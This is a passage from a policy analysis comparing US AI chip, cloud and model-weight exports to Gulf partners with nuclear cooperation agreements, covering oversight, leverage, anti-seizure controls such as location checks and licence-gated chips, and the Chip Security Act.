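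These policies show that a supplier can refuse service without a government order. But a company can change its policy at any time, and it owes no explanation to Congress or to the countries it serves. Users can also hide their location or ownership. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't cut off people who run the model themselves by closing their accounts.

### How the terms compare with Section 123

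| | Section 123 agreement | AI exports in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review by Congress | Before the agreement takes effect | Only afterwards, and only for rules |
| Published risk assessment | Required, with a classified annex | Not required |
| End-use promises | The partner's government makes them, some without an end date | Mostly companies make them, to obtain a licence or approval |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors | American officials and reports by companies |
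| Rights after a breach | Stop supply and, in some cases, demand the goods back | Stop supply, blacklist or prosecute |

The Emirati rule needed no advance review by Congress, and BIS was not legally required to seek public comment. The rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Congress can still overturn a regulation by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, but the president can veto the resolution, and by then exporters may have shipped the chips. Individual licences are largely confidential and do not go through this procedure.

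Congress can carry out even that limited review only if the administration reports its actions. Commerce never submitted its May 2025 decision to stop enforcing the diffusion rule. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about it, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision counted as a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the diffusion rule was therefore still legally in effect, a year after Commerce had announced its end.

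AI exports do not require an equivalent of the State Department's proliferation assessment for nuclear cooperation agreements. In its rule on the Emirates, Commerce lists reasons to trust the country but does not estimate the risk of diversion or mention G42's reported ties to Huawei. It calculates only the effects on paperwork, expecting about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving $950.

A Section 123 agreement binds the partner's government, whereas BIS mostly gets promises from companies. When BIS eased sales of certain chips to China in January 2026, it required the exporter to confirm that no banned user would get access, even remotely, and required the Chinese buyer to screen its customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule under which G42 imports far better chips contains no such list of duties.

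The United States also claims that its export law binds anyone who later holds a controlled chip, even if they never agreed to it. Washington can therefore tighten the terms without negotiating. In 1978 Congress had to tell the president to renegotiate with existing nuclear partners, whereas the November rule gave data centres 90 days to comply for chips they already had. But a foreign government that never agreed to a restriction has less reason to enforce it, and may resent it as India did when American law changed the terms for Tarapur.

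No international agency inspects data centres as the IAEA inspects reactors, though BIS can send its own officers. BIS required reports from G42 and Humain under the 2025 licences, but it has not published the licence conditions in full. The July rule does not provide for regular inspections of the chips that G42 now imports without a licence.

If an AI partner breaks the rules, Washington can revoke approvals, refuse new licences, blacklist companies and prosecute anyone within its reach. The Emirati rule does not give Washington the right to demand the chips back. If G42 misses its April deadline and Commerce refuses to renew its approval, the company will again need a licence for new chips, but it can keep those it has already imported.

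## Which nuclear levers carry over to chips, cloud access and model weights

If the United States broke with an AI partner, American companies could close its cloud accounts within minutes, and Washington could refuse to license any more chips. But Washington could not recall a model the partner had copied, and chips already in the country would keep running. The main writers on AI exports do not sort those exports into the four kinds of nuclear transfer, so the matches in this table are inferences.

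| Kind of transfer | AI examples | Nearest nuclear case | What the partner has after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable equipment | Chips and data centres | Tehran research reactor | Working chips, which need electricity but no fuel |
| Recurring supplies | Cloud accounts, access to a hosted model, newer chips | Fuel for the East European reactors | No cloud access and no new chips |
| Knowledge | Model weights, trained engineers | Centrifuge drawings, the Shah's engineers | Whatever it has copied or learned |
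| Legal commitments | Licence conditions, companies' promises | Consent rights, safeguards | Obligations that Washington may be unable to enforce |

### What a supplier can stop

Cloud access is the quickest to cut off, because customers can't stockpile time on a computer that someone else controls. A power reactor, by contrast, runs for months on the fuel in its core, and European operators stockpiled enough Russian fuel to last even longer.

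The customer may also recover quickly. The Czech operator ČEZ took seven years to get from a tender to its first non-Russian fuel, while a company that uses an American model over the internet can often switch to another in weeks. Large amounts of rented compute are harder to replace because few providers have enough spare chips.

Delivered chips are more like a reactor that never needs refuelling. Iran had to order a new core for the Tehran reactor eight years after the revolution, but a data centre has no such deadline. It needs power, cooling, spare parts and maintenance staff, most of which a rich oil state can find for itself.

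But chips age much faster than reactors. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect them to last only three to five years, so they consider the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest way to enforce its terms. The value of supplies still to come, *V* in the earlier account of leverage, stays high as long as each new generation of chips is much better than the last.

Model weights are harder to contain than engineering knowledge. Even with centrifuge drawings and trained staff, Iran took about two decades to start enriching uranium at Natanz. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model almost immediately on suitable hardware and easily make more copies. The copy will fall behind newer models, but it will keep all its original capabilities.

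Of the nuclear levers, legal commitments would probably carry over least well. Iran's safeguards agreement rested on an international treaty and outlasted the Shah, and even Russia and China voted for sanctions when Iran broke it. A hostile government that misused American chips would mostly be breaking promises that companies had made to the US Commerce Department, and Russia and China would have little reason to enforce those promises.

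### How fast a partner would fall behind

A simple formula shows how quickly a partner would fall behind after losing its supply of chips. Suppose that its compute equals a share *s* of the supplier's at the time of the cut-off. Each year it loses a fraction *d* of its chips, while the supplier's stock grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years its share is

*s* × ((1 − *d*) / *g*)ᵗ

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Failure rates are harder to find. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty processors or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year, though repairs would make the true loss smaller. But if chips last four years on average, roughly 25 percent would be lost each year.

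The table starts with a partner whose compute equals 5 percent of the supplier's. The results are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth and loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold growth, 9 percent loss | 1.4 percent | 0.38 percent | 0.10 percent |
| 3.3-fold growth, 25 percent loss | 1.1 percent | 0.26 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Twofold growth, 9 percent loss | 2.3 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.47 percent |
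| No growth, 9 percent loss | 4.6 percent | 4.1 percent | 3.8 percent |

Most of the decline comes from the supplier's growth. If that growth stopped, a partner would keep three quarters of its relative position for three years. The formula assumes the partner gets no chips from anyone else, and it applies a worldwide growth rate to a single supplier.

The partner could fall far behind in the race while keeping most of its capability. Suppose it had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and lost 9 percent of them a year. About 377,000 would still work after three years. Networked as one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. That number of operations was the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights.

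Some worrying uses require far less computing power than training the most advanced models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that El Capitan, the American supercomputer used for nuclear simulations, has about 44,000 advanced AMD chips. They think tens of thousands of chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. A cut-off would therefore do most to stop a partner from training models that compete with the best American ones, and much less to stop surveillance or cyberattacks that its existing chips and models already made possible.

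### What would survive a seizure

A partner's government could fall to a hostile successor, as Iran's did in 1979, and soldiers could occupy a large data centre full of American chips. Most of the controls under discussion in Washington are designed for a different danger, the smuggling of chips to China, and some would work better than others against such a seizure.

| Control | Use while relations are good | Effect after a seizure |
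|---|---|---|
| American-run data centre | The company chooses the users and guards the weights | The company can close accounts and perhaps erase weights; the chips remain |
| Location checks | They reveal chips that have moved | Little, since the chips have not moved |
| Remote disabling | The supplier can enforce its terms | Chips stop working unless the new owners defeat the mechanism |
| Inspections | Officials can count chips and examine their use | They end when the government refuses entry |
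| Staged deliveries | Each delivery is a chance to bargain | They limit how many chips the supplier has lost |

A data centre run by an American company is the closest equivalent to a black-box enrichment plant. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer joint ventures with American companies, or their subsidiaries, because Washington has more legal power over such firms. They also recommend dividing exports among companies, arguing that a government could not easily nationalise several data centres and combine their chips.

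A data centre is nevertheless easier to take over than a black-box plant. Very few people know how to run centrifuges, and a strict black-box rule would keep that knowledge from the host country. But thousands of engineers know how to run Nvidia chips, probably including some of a data centre's local staff. The American company could best protect its most valuable weights by keeping them elsewhere or erasing them before a takeover. In 1975 two American engineers removed the reactor fuel from Dalat only hours before the city fell.

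#### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A supplier can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow the area. A chip would still pass the check if a new government seized it and left it where it was. If the government disconnected the chip, the supplier would learn that something was wrong, but the check would give it no way to respond.

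Nvidia already sells an early form of such a system. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the company announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, and its records are used in BIS audits, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. That is few compared with the 500,000 chips a year the Emirates could buy under the deal announced in 2025. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

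The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would oblige the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let Commerce choose among on-site audits, location checks by a trusted server, and an American company's certification that it kept secure control of the chips. Under the last option, American operation of the chips would substitute for tracking them.

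The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill, with two others:

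- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to adversaries such as China.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment for making chips.

By October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The chip bills were still under negotiation in mid-November.

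The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

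Even if the bill passes, its effects could take years. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, the committee's text would give Commerce a year to impose the first mechanisms, two years from enactment to assess stronger ones, and up to two more to require them. By the last deadline, many of the chips that partners own today would be obsolete.

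#### Switching chips off

Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes a less direct means of control, in which chips would need a regularly renewed licence to run at full performance. The supplier could then disable a seized data centre by not renewing the licences.

Chips that need recurring licences from the supplier would depend on it much as a reactor depends on fuel deliveries. Of all these controls, this one would do most against a hostile successor government, but partners would also like it least. India insisted on a fuel reserve after its experience at Tarapur, and a government buying licensed chips might likewise demand several years of licences in advance, or it might buy Chinese chips.

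Physical possession is the main technical problem. A state that had seized hundreds of thousands of identical chips would have enough to take many of them apart in search of a way around the licence, and a single reliable method might unlock the rest. The supplier would also have to protect the system that issues licences, because anyone who broke into it could disrupt data centres in friendly countries.

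The passages of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes require ways to verify whether chips have been diverted, but not a way to switch chips off.

#### Inspections and staged deliveries

Rehman objects to the bill's "periodic" audits, arguing that inspectors need to arrive at random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspectors do, so that a company can't move incriminating equipment before they come. Audits are also only one of the options open to Commerce. Rehman reads the bill as allowing but not requiring the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. The United States never kept a complete inventory of its nuclear exports either.

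Inspections depend on the government's consent, as Iran has shown repeatedly. Thorough inspections before a seizure would still be useful afterward, because Washington would at least know what it had lost.

Staged deliveries need no new technology. If a partner receives a year's worth of chips at a time, the supplier loses only the chips already delivered if there is a revolution. The partner also has a reason to keep its promises until the next shipment. The first licences for G42 and Humain worked roughly like this, but the July 2026 rule ended this for G42.

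Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested rough limits in May 2025. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, but thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on track for frontier data centres. The right limits will have risen because frontier data centres have grown.

Partners dislike staged deliveries because the supplier can hold back later shipments, which is also what gives the supplier leverage. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman argues for fixed delivery schedules because chips are at their best for only a short time and delays cut the return on investment. A guaranteed schedule helps the partner plan but gives the supplier fewer chances to bargain.

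### Could a partner turn to China?

A better Chinese substitute raises *A* in the earlier account of leverage and weakens an American threat. The Gulf provided a partial test in late 2023, when the Biden administration restricted Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Major projects stalled, and Chinese firms offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Gulf policymakers used these offers to some extent, but ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that they preferred American technology and were frustrated at losing it.

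Chinese buyers still want American hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Based on the power needs of recent Gulf projects, that could be half a million chips or more. If Chinese companies go to such trouble to get Nvidia chips, Chinese manufacturers probably have few comparable chips to export. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its output has probably grown since, so the figure is a poor guide to what China could export in 2027.

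Beijing is also trying to reduce its dependence. Lawfare describes China approving imports of American chips while holding them back, which fits a government that needs the chips now but wants its own industry to replace them. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, agrees that American export controls have slowed Chinese AI but argues that they also pushed China to develop its own chips and software.

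Models are much easier to replace than chips. The best models with published weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. A partner that lost access to American models could download a Chinese one and run it on the American chips it already had, and Washington could not stop it from using either. A threat to cut off models alone is therefore fairly weak, except for work that needs the latest model.

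Gulf investors have been putting money into technology outside both countries. Just Security notes that the Emirati fund MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and that Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Neither could replace Nvidia's chips, but such investments would give the Gulf states other partners to turn to if relations with Washington worsened.

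### What the partner can withhold

American companies also want capital and energy from the Gulf. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* identifies these as the region's main attractions, since data centres need enormous amounts of both. In this respect the Emirates are in a stronger position than the Shah was in 1975. He offered to pay a fifth of the cost of one American enrichment plant, whereas Emirati investors have more than $1 trillion invested in the United States.

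The Emirates also have military value to the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links the looser export terms to the Emirates' growing part in American strategy towards Iran. A government that hosts American forces can hint that their access to its bases depends on its access to chips. But the Emirates also depend on the United States. They came under Iranian fire in 2026 and need American air defences, just as South Korea needed American troops in 1975.

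This mutual dependence makes the threat of a cut-off less credible, because the United States would also lose from it. But some of the promises may be overstated. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that large investment pledges often include projects already under way. They would rather have used the chips to bargain for an end to joint military exercises with China, limits on Huawei equipment and investment, and better access for American forces.

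A large American-run data centre on Gulf territory would give the host further leverage. Soliman sees such centres as a way for American companies to serve customers across Asia and Africa. A host that seized one or cut off its electricity would therefore harm customers in other countries as well as the American owner. Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain applies better here than it did to most reactors, because the company still owns an expensive plant that it cannot move. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that the United States escaped its dependence on the region's oil and should not create a similar one in AI.

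### The dispute over wide diffusion

The Trump administration, Nvidia and some Gulf specialists favour spreading American AI widely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that lost sales mean less money for American jobs and research. Soliman adds that the United States must build more compute abroad to keep its lead over China, and that building it in the Gulf will keep the region tied to American technology. The Center on Global Energy Policy describes the policy as a gamble that extra revenue and innovation will outweigh the risk of advanced technology reaching adversaries, and considers it unclear which side is right.

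Supporters of tighter limits include members of both parties in Congress. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, backs location checks as a way to deny adversaries computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would allow exports to the Gulf, with caps, security conditions and a way to end supply. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence institute RUSI, focuses more on the risks of what the recipients themselves could do with the technology, including surveillance, repression and military use.

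SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. It also expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and to rent computers abroad mainly to run finished models. If so, the rule will change where Chinese companies do their work more than how much of it they do.

Much of the disagreement is about whether using American technology makes a country more loyal. CSET fears diffusion that would be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". Nobody has tested the effect on loyalty for AI, but the East European reactors offer some evidence. Selling fuel for them brought Russia revenue and protection from sanctions, but most of the buyers joined NATO and armed Ukraine. American chips may likewise bring in money and create an interest in good relations without determining which side a partner takes.

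The other main question is whether the United States would lose its chance by waiting. If Chinese chips will soon be good and plentiful, it makes sense to win customers now, even on loose terms. If they will remain scarce for several years, Washington has time to insist on conditions. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably at its peak for years to come. That gives the United States a reason to bargain hard before delivery, as it did with the Shah, but it also gives a partner a reason to wait.

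### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares controls on AI chips with controls on fissile material. These proposals are about preventing dangerous uses. The nuclear comparison can help with the narrower question of whether a supplier keeps its influence over a partner, even if AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon.

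The most serious objection to applying nuclear controls to AI is that AI has no counterpart to fissile material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA can work with a definite quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. There is no equivalent number of chips that makes a country dangerous. Better software lets the same chips do more each year, and the chips that train a weapons model can also run a hospital's software. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is convenient to write into a rule, but crossing it doesn't produce a sudden change in what a developer's model can do.

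Chips share some useful features with nuclear material. They are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them use too much electricity to hide easily. Officials can therefore count them, at least in principle. The comparison fails for model weights because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied.

The US government controlled enrichment and weapons design from the start, whereas AI is developed by private companies that decide for themselves which countries to serve and whether to publish a model. The difference is smaller for equipment, because Westinghouse and Kraftwerk Union were companies too, and their governments still decided whether they could export a reactor. The US government has similar power over chips but much less over model weights, especially once a company has published them.

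AI also changes far faster than nuclear technology. The Shah's negotiators argued for four years over plants that would have run for decades. In four years, an AI partner could wear out one generation of chips and buy another, and the original terms might no longer fit the technology. This makes detailed long-term agreements risky for both sides. Rapid change also gives the supplier leverage that reactor exporters lacked, because a partner that wants to keep up must come back for new equipment every few years. That leverage would last only as long as American chips stayed well ahead of the alternatives.
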